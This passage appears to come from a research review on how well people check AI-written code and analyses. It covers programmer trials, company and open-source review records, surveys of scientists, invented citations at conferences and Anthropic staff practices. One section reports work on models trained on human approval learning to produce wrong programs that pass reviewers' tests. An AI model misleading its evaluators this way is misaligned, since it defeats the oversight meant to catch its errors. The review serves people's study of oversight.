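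A person whose job is to check the AI should be evaluated differently. The organisation already has the AI's answers, so her independent judgment is useful only if it sometimes helps her catch a wrong one. If she adopts every answer, her accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, but her review adds nothing. Anyone who treats her approval as an independent second opinion will also be overconfident. Two independent judges with these error rates would both be wrong in 2% of cases, but if she copies the AI, both will be wrong in 10%.

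An AI developer could make this mistake with a safety assessment. Suppose an agent's analyses are usually better than a researcher's, and the company asks her to confirm the agent's conclusion that a new model does not scheme. If she confirms it because the agent is usually right, the company gains no new evidence about the model. If she reaches a different conclusion, even one that is probably wrong, the company has a reason to run another experiment before releasing the model.

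Experts who resist advice can therefore be useful as checkers. The national security professionals' reluctance to take advice is a weakness when they have to make the best forecast alone, but it keeps their judgment independent when they check other work. That independence helps only if they are good enough to notice some of the errors.

An expert can benefit from the AI and remain independent. She can record her own answer first, report any disagreement, and still act on the AI's answer if nobody can investigate further. This saves less time than accepting the output right away.

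Repeating the whole task also becomes a less efficient way to check for ordinary mistakes as the AI improves. If the AI in the example were right about 990 patients, the doctor would still catch 8 of its 10 errors, but she would disagree with it 206 times. Finding each error would take about 26 further tests, compared with about three when the AI was right about 900.

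## Trials and field studies of programmers using AI

Programmers can test an AI's code by running it, a check that pilots and radiologists usually lack. A program that crashes is easy to reject, but one that runs without errors can still be unsafe or measure the wrong thing, and a successful run may make the programmer too confident in the code.

### Insecure code and confident programmers

An early trial found this problem in computer security. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), 47 people wrote short programs in which it was easy to leave a security hole. Thirty-three could use an assistant based on Codex, an OpenAI code-completion model, and the other 14 could not. Everyone could search the internet. Two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates and only 15% were professionals. The table shows how many wrote fully secure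 code.

| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database | 36% | 50% |

On a fifth task, which used C, the two groups' code was about equally secure. On every task, people with the assistant rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than people without it did. Within the assisted group, those who wrote insecure code trusted the assistant more than those who wrote secure code. On the folder task, their average trust ratings were 4.0 and 1.5, respectively.

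Testing did not always help. One participant received signing code that failed to run, worked out from the error messages that a line was missing, wrote tests, and submitted the code once it passed them. The code signed messages correctly but insecurely, and the tests did not catch this because the participant had not thought to test for it.

Knowledge of security seems to have offered some protection. Across all five tasks, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high for people with the assistant, and about half as high for people who had never taken a security class. Both estimates are close to the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056 and p = 0.049). People with security experience also copied less of the assistant's output on two tasks. On one of these, the database task, they copied 7% of its suggestions, while the others copied 25%. They were no more selective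 on the signing task, where the usual flaw was a poor source of random numbers inside a software library. That flaw may have been hard to see even for people who knew about security.

The rates of insecure code in this trial are out of date. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024) describes an experiment by Sandoval and others in which AI users produced only 10% more security bugs. It also describes a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3%. Models have changed greatly since then. The gap between programmers' confidence and the security of their code may last longer, because a programmer who cannot recognise a security flaw has no reason to feel less confident as flaws become rarer.

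### Experienced developers and their own speed

The participants in a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, were much more expert. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The table scales the results to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

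| | Minutes with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The developers were slower with AI but believed they had been faster. Estimates from the machine learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, were even further from the measured result.

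The developers were careful about accepting the AI's code. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, most reported making major changes to AI code, and they spent about 9% of their time reviewing or cleaning up AI output. But they misjudged how the tool affected their speed overall. They were free to ignore it on tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, but screen recordings show that they used it on about 84% of those tasks. Some said that working with AI took less effort, which could be a good reason to accept a slower pace but does not explain why they thought they were faster.

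The developers probably did not notice the slowdown because they never found out how long the same task would have taken without AI. They were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longer, and they could learn from those predictions because they saw how long each task took. The slowdown was also greater on tasks they knew well, so their expertise made the AI less useful to them without making them aware of it.

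Less experienced programmers may be less critical of individual suggestions. Saarland University's *Software developers show less constructive scepticism when using AI assistants* (2025) describes a study of 19 students, 12 working in human pairs and seven with GitHub Copilot. Those with Copilot accepted suggestions without examining them more often than those in pairs. This evidence is only suggestive, because the groups were tiny and doubts are easier to observe when two people have to talk to each other.

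### Why METR could not repeat its trial

METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In February, METR (2026) reported that tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new developers 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect. METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up now, but calls its data very weak evidence about the size of the speedup.

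The main difficulty was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

If developers withhold even a few tasks from an experiment, the results can miss most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that each take 4 hours by hand and 3.8 hours with AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. AI reduces her total time by 35%. If she leaves out the tenth task, the experiment will show a saving of 5%.

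METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agents ran.

A developer who expects AI to save 18 hours has good reason to refuse to work without it, so refusal alone doesn't show bias. But developers in the first trial were wrong about the benefit, and the developers with the strongest beliefs are now the least willing to have those beliefs tested. METR still regards self-reported speedups as unreliable. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which each developer uses AI for all tasks or none.

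### Learning a new tool with an assistant

Checking AI code also takes skill, which people may not acquire if the AI does the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the full solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

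The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The assistant group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gap in quiz scores was largest on debugging questions, which test the skill closest to catching an AI's mistakes. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and fixed them on their own, which is probably how they learned.

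People without AI scored higher on average at every level of general coding experience. Even a senior programmer is a beginner with a library she has never used. Anthropic, which published a summary of the study, describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the people with AI into six patterns of use.

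| Pattern | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began by asking questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had the AI fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

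The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%. The 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The two highest scorers had let the AI write their code, like the people in the first row, but then spent a few more minutes asking questions until they understood it. However, people chose how to use the assistant, so those curious enough to ask about concepts might have scored well anyway. An average of two people is also weak evidence.

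The experiment did not ask participants to find mistakes in AI code. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure how much they would still know a month later. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents, which require less thought from the user than a chat assistant. In their first pilot study, 35% of the comparison group, who were supposed to work without AI, used it anyway, as did about 25% in the second pilot despite clearer warnings.

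In a logic-puzzle experiment reported in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026), people who requested AI help did worse than others once it was no longer available. Their earlier scores with AI also overpredicted how well they would do alone. A manager who judged engineers by their AI-assisted work could likewise overestimate their ability to review code.

The best programmers may be an exception. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Users' skill grew more slowly where their practice records suggested that AI was replacing their own practice, except among users on the rosters of two elite contests. Elite programmers may use AI in ways that help them learn, but the paper suggests that selection plays a part, because the contests test people without AI and so exclude those who have let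 it replace their practice.

### Wrong programs that pass inspection

Bowkis and colleagues warn that training a model on human approval, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), leaves the errors that reviewers miss. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how well people could judge a model's output before and after the model underwent RLHF.

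For the programming part, Wen and colleagues recruited ten students with Python experience. The students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could write and run their own tests. In a pilot study, people had usually written only two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem, as a stand-in for human approval.

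After training, the model's programs were barely more correct, but the students approved them more often. The students' overall error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, and the share of wrong programs they accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. Another 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer to questions about long stories. Their error rate also rose, from 42.9% to 58.5% with one kind of reward and from 40.8% to 48.2% with another.

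The students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. Before training, a wrong program typically failed the first test a student wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed every test. These programs were also less readable, so students relied more on tests and less on understanding the code. This differs from ordinary automation bias because the students did look for evidence themselves, but their usual way of checking had become less effective.

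Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute what caused this. Their review, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The system that rewarded answers was not given the story. A model that cannot work out the right answer and is rewarded only for sounding convincing has little else to learn.

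When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They saw no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. Wen's team told them that it had limited the information deliberately, because real reviewers also lack time to read everything.

The programming result is less clearly in doubt. The code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the solutions, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. But Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the two story experiments, and they did not retrain the programming model or repeat any of the tests with people. The students did accept more wrong programs after the model was trained, but it is still unclear whether ordinary training, with enough information and a better model, would have the same effect. Chandna and colleagues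 accept that rewarding human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

### A company that doubled its output

Company records can show what happens over years of ordinary work, whereas trials last hours or weeks and their participants know they are being studied. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged code changes per engineer within a year. By the end of the study period, the company had labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-written.

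| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI system reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that reverted earlier ones fell slightly. It should have risen if reviewers had simply started accepting whatever AI produced, because more bad code would have entered the codebase and needed undoing. The typical change also became larger, so the gain does not seem to come from splitting work into trivial pieces.

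Reviewers also did not treat AI-written changes more leniently than others. A study by He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written changes were about as likely as the rest to receive a human review, but they received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. This looks more like caution than deference, although the AI-written changes may have been more complex than other changes of the same size.

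Review became thinner because total changes grew to 3.1 times their earlier number, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 changes at the start, there were 310 at the end, and the number left unreviewed rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65. People did more careful reviewing than before, but it covered a much smaller share of the code.

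This was partly a company decision, since managers sent some changes through AI review and automatic approval. Whether it amounts to complacency depends on how many errors the AI reviewers catch. Researchers have only begun to evaluate such systems, as He and colleagues note.

### What reverts cannot reveal

A change is reverted only if someone notices a problem and chooses to undo the change rather than patch it. He and colleagues warn that reverts do not capture defects, incidents or code that becomes harder to maintain. They found no sudden drop in quality, but cannot rule out a gradual one.

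The revert rate can stay the same while errors rise sharply. Suppose 4 changes in 100 contain an error, and developers notice and revert half of those, for a revert rate of 2%. If errors double to 8 in 100 but developers notice only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%, but unnoticed errors have tripled from 2 to 6 in 100. Developers might well notice a smaller share of errors when they read less of the code.

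This problem is worse in research code. Customers may complain when their software breaks, but a test with a revealing file name, as in the scheming example, still runs, so nobody has a reason to revert it. The company in the study also differs from an AI developer in other ways, so code review records from AI companies are a better guide to how research staff behave.

Other data on software quality are less reassuring. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* reports on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals by DORA, a Google research team, in which greater use of AI was associated with more changes that teams had to roll back or patch after release. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data on 22,000 developers from the analytics company Faros AI. By May 2026, bugs per developer and incidents per change had both grown several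 times faster than individual output. Developers may have produced more bugs partly because they wrote more code, but the rise in incidents per change suggests that the average change had become riskier.

None of these sources is a randomized trial of teams with and without AI, so they cannot show whether AI caused the problems. The company that He and colleagues studied had unlimited access to AI tools and many new code projects. They regard it as an unusually favourable case, so quality may have held up there but fallen at other companies.

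### Who gets less review in open source

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers the public review records of 224 organisations with open-source AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no trace of AI, and this rate stayed roughly constant from early 2024. The rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower.

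That gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, which suggests that a small number of very productive people account for it. The review rate for "fleet operators", apparently people who run many AI agents at once, fell below 30%. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so their work was already reviewed less often than other contributors' work.

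*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI in open-source projects closed without an explicit review, and that 67.5% came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved changes from contributors with little ownership faster and with less scrutiny than changes from core members. These newcomers may have been doing simpler tasks, but they were also the least able to notice when the AI had misunderstood the project.

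### Domain expertise in 400,000 sessions

The largest dataset on expertise is in *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), by the AI developer Anthropic. The paper analyses about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's programming agent, from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task's domain, rather than in programming, from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used Python can count as an expert if she knows exactly which rules a Python script for her accounts must follow.

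Sessions with novices achieved "verified success" 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. A session counted as a verified success if Claude judged it successful and found solid evidence, such as passing tests. The comparison adjusts for the kind of work, its estimated value and the month. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject helped almost as much as mastery.

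In sessions with errors, failed tests or a frustrated user, experts reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up on 19% of these sessions without producing any code, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

A background in software made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. This suggests that, for a researcher at an AI developer, knowing how an experiment should work may matter more than being able to code it.

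Experts also delegated more work with each instruction. A typical expert instruction led Claude to take 12 actions and write about 3,200 words, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice. Experts probably give clearer instructions, which lets an agent work longer without going wrong. But they also have more output to check, and the analysis does not show how much of it they read.

These measurements need caution because Anthropic sells Claude Code, and its model judged both the users' expertise and the success of its own work. Anthropic reports that the ratings fit independent records, such as whether a session changed any code, but it could not see whether people later used the results or found mistakes in them.

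The two ratings also overlap. Claude rated users as more expert partly because they asked it to verify particular things and corrected it, and both habits should make passing tests more likely. The link between rated expertise and success may therefore reflect that careful users succeed more often, whether or not they know more.

The measure of success has a more serious flaw for studying automation bias, because a user's explicit approval could count as evidence of verified success. If a user accepted a flawed analysis and told Claude it was exactly what she needed, her overreliance could have helped the session count as a success.

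## How scientists say they check AI-written code and analyses

Anthropic's session records contain little evidence of how users decided that a result was correct, because much of that checking happens outside the chat. Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly. In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 527 written accounts by researchers who program. In each account, a researcher describes one recent task, how they used an AI tool for it, and how they decided whether the output was acceptable.

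The accounts come from a survey in July and August 2025. Almost all respondents worked in the United States, mostly at universities, and 40% were student research assistants. They had programmed for a median of six years, but only 9% worked in computer or information science. Most were scientists who write code for their own research, and 62% named ChatGPT as their main AI tool.

### What researchers said they did

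O'Brien and colleagues drew up lists of tasks and checks from a random fifth of the accounts. All three researchers then labelled two batches of 25 accounts independently. After the second batch, their agreement score was 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. O'Brien labelled the rest.

They counted a check only if the account explicitly mentioned it. If someone wrote only that she looked at the finished plot, they did not count her as having run the code, though she must have done so. They took "I tested it" to mean running the code, unless the account mentioned a formal set of tests. They excluded 21 accounts they could not label, which left 506.

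| Reported check | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
| Inspected the output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Looked at a plot | 16.2% |
| Used their own knowledge or intuition | 11.1% |
| Consulted documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared the output with a known result | 7.5% |
| Asked the AI to explain | 2.8% |
| Ran automated tests | 2.8% |
| Asked another person to check | 2.0% |
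| Checked the mathematics by hand | 1.2% |
| Used a second AI tool | 0.4% |

About 44% of accounts mentioned more than one check, but many of these checks rely only on the exchange between the researcher and the AI. O'Brien and colleagues contrast them with checks that use independent evidence, such as a colleague's review or a hand calculation. At most about 20% of accounts mentioned consulting a reference or a colleague, comparing against a known result, or calculating by hand.

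In their programming generally, 29% of the respondents used unit tests (small automated checks of individual functions) at least half the time, and 34% used code review that often. They may have considered a single AI-assisted task too small for either, or used them without mentioning it.

Running the code was the only check in 35% of accounts of debugging and 21% of accounts of preparing data, compared with about 12% for mathematical computing and 13% for statistical analysis. Running the code is an obvious way to see whether an error message has gone away, but a fix can remove the message by changing what the code calculates.

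Researchers most often checked plots by looking at them, which may be enough when someone has asked for different colours. O'Brien and colleagues do not conclude that researchers check too little, because the right amount of checking depends on the task and the researchers' accounts rarely give enough detail to judge it.

Some researchers were careful, including one who made two small data files whose answers were easy to work out and ran the AI's code on them. But another admitted reading less of the code and relying more on running it as the work became longer and more complicated, when a hidden mistake is probably hardest to notice.

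### Experience and confidence

People reported similar checks regardless of their programming experience. For each of the five most common checks, people who mentioned it had about as much experience as those who did not. The number of checks people reported was also almost uncorrelated with their experience (r = −0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1).

The survey counted kinds of checks, not how likely each was to find an error, so it doesn't show that novices check as well as experienced programmers. Two researchers may both say they inspected the output, but perhaps only one would notice that a reaction time of 20 milliseconds is too fast to be real. The survey also measured years of programming, not domain expertise.

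Respondents rated how confident they were that they could do the task alone, that the tool could do it, and that they could judge the result. Confidence in doing the task alone rose with experience (r = 0.28), while confidence in the tool stayed flat (r = −0.01). People with less than about four years of experience tended to rate the tool above themselves, while those with more tended to rate themselves higher.

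The novices trusted themselves less than experienced programmers did, but they did not trust AI more. The pasteurisation experiments suggested that people rely on automation when they trust it more than themselves. If so, novices should still rely on AI more than experienced programmers do. But every respondent described a task they had chosen to use AI for, so the survey mostly misses the occasions when people distrusted it and worked without it.

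People's confidence in their own evaluation was barely correlated with the number of checks they reported (0.05). It was more strongly correlated with their confidence in doing the task alone (0.30) and in the tool (0.33). Those two kinds of confidence were almost unrelated to each other, so together they account for about 20% of the variation in evaluation confidence, compared with less than 1% for the number of checks.

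People who could do the task themselves have good reason to feel better able to judge the result. Confidence in the tool is a worse reason, because a reliable tool makes the output more likely to be right but does not make anyone better at noticing errors. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that trust may partly replace checking, though they also note that short written accounts may be too crude to reveal a real link between checks and confidence. In either case, a manager who wants to know how well someone checked an analysis should ask which checks they did rather than how confident they are.

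### Accepting more code at once

The accounts came from a larger survey of 868 scientists. O'Brien, Parker and colleagues (2025), in *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists*, examined who felt most productive with AI. They scored each person's perceived productivity by averaging their agreement with nine statements, such as that they completed programming tasks faster with the tool. The average score among the 623 AI users who had one was 3.9 out of 5.

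The best single predictor of a high score was the number of lines of AI-written code that people typically accepted at once (r = 0.31). It explained about 10% of the variation in scores. One of the nine statements was about producing more lines of code, but the correlation was still 0.28 without that statement.

Less experienced programmers also felt more productive than more experienced ones, especially if they made little use of testing, code review and similar practices. The statistical model combines these practices into one score. At a score of 0, it predicts a productivity rating of 4.3 for someone with one year of programming experience and 3.7 for someone with 20 years. At a score of about 2.7, it predicts 3.9 for both.

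One possible explanation is that tests and reviewers expose mistakes that beginners would otherwise miss, leaving them less impressed with the tool. Experienced programmers may notice more of these mistakes without formal tests. But the statistical model explains only 4% of the variation in ratings, so most of the differences in people's ratings have other causes.

The survey did not measure the quality of anyone's code. Beginners may feel more productive because AI does help them more, and some people who accept hundreds of lines later rewrite them. However, the experienced developers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down, so feeling productive is weak evidence of being productive. A researcher who judges her progress by how much code she accepts will also see checking mainly as a delay.

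### Confidence in AI among other professionals

O'Brien and colleagues took their confidence questions from *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 319 knowledge workers in many occupations. The workers gave 936 examples of tasks in which they had used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

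The survey by Lee and colleagues related confidence to whether people said they had thought critically, while the one by O'Brien and colleagues related it to how sure people were of their own evaluation. Both results would make sense if trust in a tool replaced some checking, or if people had checked a tool often, found few errors and then reasonably checked it less.

Respondents in Lee's survey named time pressure and unfamiliar subjects among the obstacles to critical thinking. They also described relying on AI for routine or low-stakes tasks, which may be sensible when an error would do little harm. Unfamiliarity is a more worrying obstacle, because people are least likely to recognise a mistake by chance in a subject they do not know.

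### How far to trust these accounts

Both surveys depend on what people remember and choose to report. Professionals can sincerely misreport what they saw, as did the airline pilots who remembered signs of an engine fire that had never appeared. O'Brien and colleagues regard their counts as lower bounds because people may leave out checks they consider obvious, but people may also exaggerate their diligence when asked. Lee and colleagues gave participants examples of critical thinking before the questions, such as verifying a piece of code. The examples helped participants understand the term but may also have prompted them to report more critical thinking.

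The scientists also chose to take part. The invitations went to online communities for scientific programming and to 18,851 addresses at the University of Michigan, so people interested in programming were probably more likely to answer. Only AI users described a task, so the 527 accounts leave out some of the most sceptical researchers. Among 210 people who explained why they had not adopted AI tools, 40 mentioned inaccurate output.

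The tools have changed too. Only 15 of the 506 respondents mainly used Claude Code or Cursor, which can run code and fix errors on their own. Researchers who use agents now, including the AI company staff Anthropic has surveyed separately, often receive code that already runs and has passed tests written by the same agent, so running it again adds little. They have to judge whether the agent tested the right thing, and the 2025 accounts contain almost no evidence on how well people do that.

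### An analysis that runs and gives the wrong answer

One respondent in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues asked an AI tool for help with a "somewhat complicated join" of two data tables, an operation that combines rows with matching values. Joins are a common source of errors that produce no warning.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a new training method makes a model more honest. She gives the old and new models the same 10,000 prompts and records in a table whether each answer is deceptive. A second table lists each prompt's topics, with one row per topic, so a prompt about medicine, law, money and family appears four times. 8,000 prompts have one topic and 2,000 have four.

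She asks an AI agent to add the topics and compare the two models. The agent joins the tables by prompt number and calculates the share of rows with a deceptive answer. But the join lists every answer to a four-topic prompt four times, so the table now has 16,000 rows, and half of them come from one-fifth of the prompts.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers to the 8,000 one-topic prompts | 800 | 1,200 |
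| Deceptive answers to the 2,000 four-topic prompts | 200 | 40 |
| True rate, out of 10,000 prompts | 10.0% | 12.4% |
| Reported rate, out of 16,000 rows | 10.0% | 8.5% |

The new method has made the model more deceptive, but the analysis reports an improvement because the join gave the four-topic prompts four times their proper weight. The training reduced deception on those prompts and increased it on others.

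The most common checks would probably miss this mistake. The code runs without an error, and the output looks plausible. A bar chart would show the modest improvement the researcher was hoping for. The old model's rate is correct, so comparing it with an earlier result would reassure the researcher. Reading the code might not help either, because the join is a normal command and would be harmless if each prompt had only one topic. An automated test would catch the mistake only if its sample data included a prompt with several topics.

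The researcher could catch the mistake in a minute or so by counting the rows before and after the join, or by counting the deceptive answers in the original file and dividing by 10,000. But she has to know that joins can duplicate rows. Someone who has made this mistake before is likely to count the rows automatically, even if she would only write in a survey that she "inspected the output".

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects an earlier published analysis of 50 survey papers on language models, which had reported that 17.0% of their citations led to no identifiable work. The program, which AI may or may not have helped write, ran to completion, but it attached stray text to valid identifiers, which made real papers look untraceable, and extracted no citations from 16 of the 50 papers. After a reader questioned the figures, İlter repeated the analysis from the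 papers' source files and found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%. The first estimate was more than 100 times too high.

### Invented references in accepted papers

Language models sometimes invent references, and anyone can look up whether a cited paper exists. Invented references in published papers therefore give some indication of how often researchers use AI output without checking it. By contrast, outsiders can rarely tell how many published analyses contain a bad join.

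The best-known count of invented references covers NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. In *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, Shmatko, Adam and colleagues scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers. They list 100 references they confirmed were invented, in 53 papers, or about 1.1% of those scanned (the article also gives the number of papers as 51). At least three reviewers had assessed each paper.

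Readers would need no expertise to spot some of the references, which name authors such as "John Doe and Jane Smith" or "Firstname Lastname". Others combine a real title with the wrong authors, or real authors with a title they never wrote. One paper accounts for 13 of the 100 references.

Shmatko and colleagues work for GPTZero, which sells the tool they used, and they recommend it in their article to authors, reviewers and conference organisers. Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, reports that another major conference, ICLR, had already hired the company to check submissions. GPTZero therefore benefits when the problem looks serious. But it published every reference on its list, so others can verify them, and the researchers behind one of the papers acknowledged a mistake and supplied the correct reference. The company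 also says a person confirmed each case, because its tool flags anything it cannot find online, including some genuine works.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyzes the same 100 references, so it is not a second count. Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) provide one in *Phantom References*. Using their own software, they estimate that about one in 20 NeurIPS papers from 2025 contains at least two references that are probably invented, though usually fewer than 1% of all references are. That is several times GPTZero's figure. GPTZero listed only cases that a person had confirmed, and it puts the total in the hundreds, so its list is probably incomplete. The higher estimate may include some false alarms, a danger that İlter's correction illustrates.

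*HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) reports nearly 300 papers with invented references at three computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers were at EMNLP 2025, the most recent of these conferences.

Many of these authors study language models for a living, so they presumably knew that models invent references. Like the pilots who knew that a warning message alone does not prove there is a fire, they seem not to have applied what they knew. But one careless co-author can put an invented reference in a paper, so the share of papers affected does not measure the share of researchers who fail to check. The reviewers were trusting the authors, not an AI system, so their failure is also different from automation bias.

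### How the conferences responded

The NeurIPS board told Goldman that determining what the findings implied would take much more work, and that wrong references do not necessarily invalidate a paper's content. It suggested that authors might have given a language model a partial description of a source and asked for a formatted reference. This could easily explain a reference to a real paper with altered author names, but it less convincingly explains 13 invented references in one paper.

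The critical blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) raises the question of what an invented reference implies about the rest of a paper. An invented reference shows that the authors let at least one piece of false text through, though it does not show that the experiments are wrong. Readers cannot easily tell whether the authors checked the AI-written code more carefully.

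Under its 2025 policy, NeurIPS could already revoke a paper's publication if its authors had used AI-generated references without verifying them. In its 2026 handbook, NeurIPS acknowledges many cases of invented citations and calls them a violation of its code of conduct.

ACL 2026, a leading computational linguistics conference, rejected more than 100 papers it had already accepted, after experts confirmed that some of their references did not exist. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that verify citations, reports that ICLR 2026 also rejected papers confirmed to have nonexistent references, and that the conference's automated checker raised many false alarms.

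Such penalties change whether a check is worth an author's time. Suppose 1% of papers like hers contain an invented reference, and she can look up her 60 references in half an hour and would find 90% of any invented ones. If an invented reference would only mean spending an hour on a correction, the check saves her about half a minute on average, so she has little reason to do it. If the conference would reject the paper and waste 100 hours of work, the check saves her 54 minutes on average, which is more than the half hour it takes.

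Software can also make checking references faster and cheaper. Russinovich and colleagues scanned one conference's papers for about four cents each. An author would still have to look into the references the software flagged, but that takes far less time than looking up all 60.

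## Records from inside AI developers

Outsiders cannot watch how an AI company's staff check the work of their own models, so they depend largely on what the companies publish. Anthropic has published several detailed accounts, but these describe a single company that sells the tool its staff use, and other developers may work differently.

### What staff hand over

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers that August, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 internal Claude Code transcripts. On average, staff said they used Claude in 59% of their daily work, up from 28% a year earlier. But more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work.

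Respondents may have understood "fully delegate" differently, as anything from no checking to light checking, so their answers may reflect less caution than they suggest. Suppose an engineer uses Claude in 59% of her work and fully delegates 20%. She supervises Claude on the other 39%, but the survey doesn't show whether she reads every line of that work or skims it.

The sample also has limits. Of the 132 respondents, 68 answered posts on internal messaging channels and 64 were among 207 people the researchers contacted directly, a response rate of 31%. The researchers interviewed the first 53 people to respond. Staff with strong opinions about Claude were probably more likely to take part. The answers were not anonymous, so people may have exaggerated Claude's benefits, and anyone who approved AI code without reading it had a good reason not to say so.

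Interviewees mostly delegated tasks that were easy to verify, low-stakes, self-contained or boring. The first two criteria fit the rule that a check is worthwhile only when its expected benefit outweighs the effort. Boredom is a worse reason to delegate, because someone who finds a task tedious may also find checking it tedious. On average, staff said they would not have enjoyed doing 44% of their Claude-assisted work themselves.

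One person said that throwaway debugging or research code "goes straight to Claude". This makes sense for an exploratory chart. It is riskier if a number from that chart ends up in a paper or a safety assessment, because researchers might never go back to check the code.

Many staff started by giving AI simple tasks and delegated harder ones as their trust grew. One engineer compared their use of Claude Code to their use of Google Maps. They first used Google Maps only for unfamiliar routes, later for routes with an unfamiliar last mile, and eventually for their daily commute, trusting "that it considered all options".

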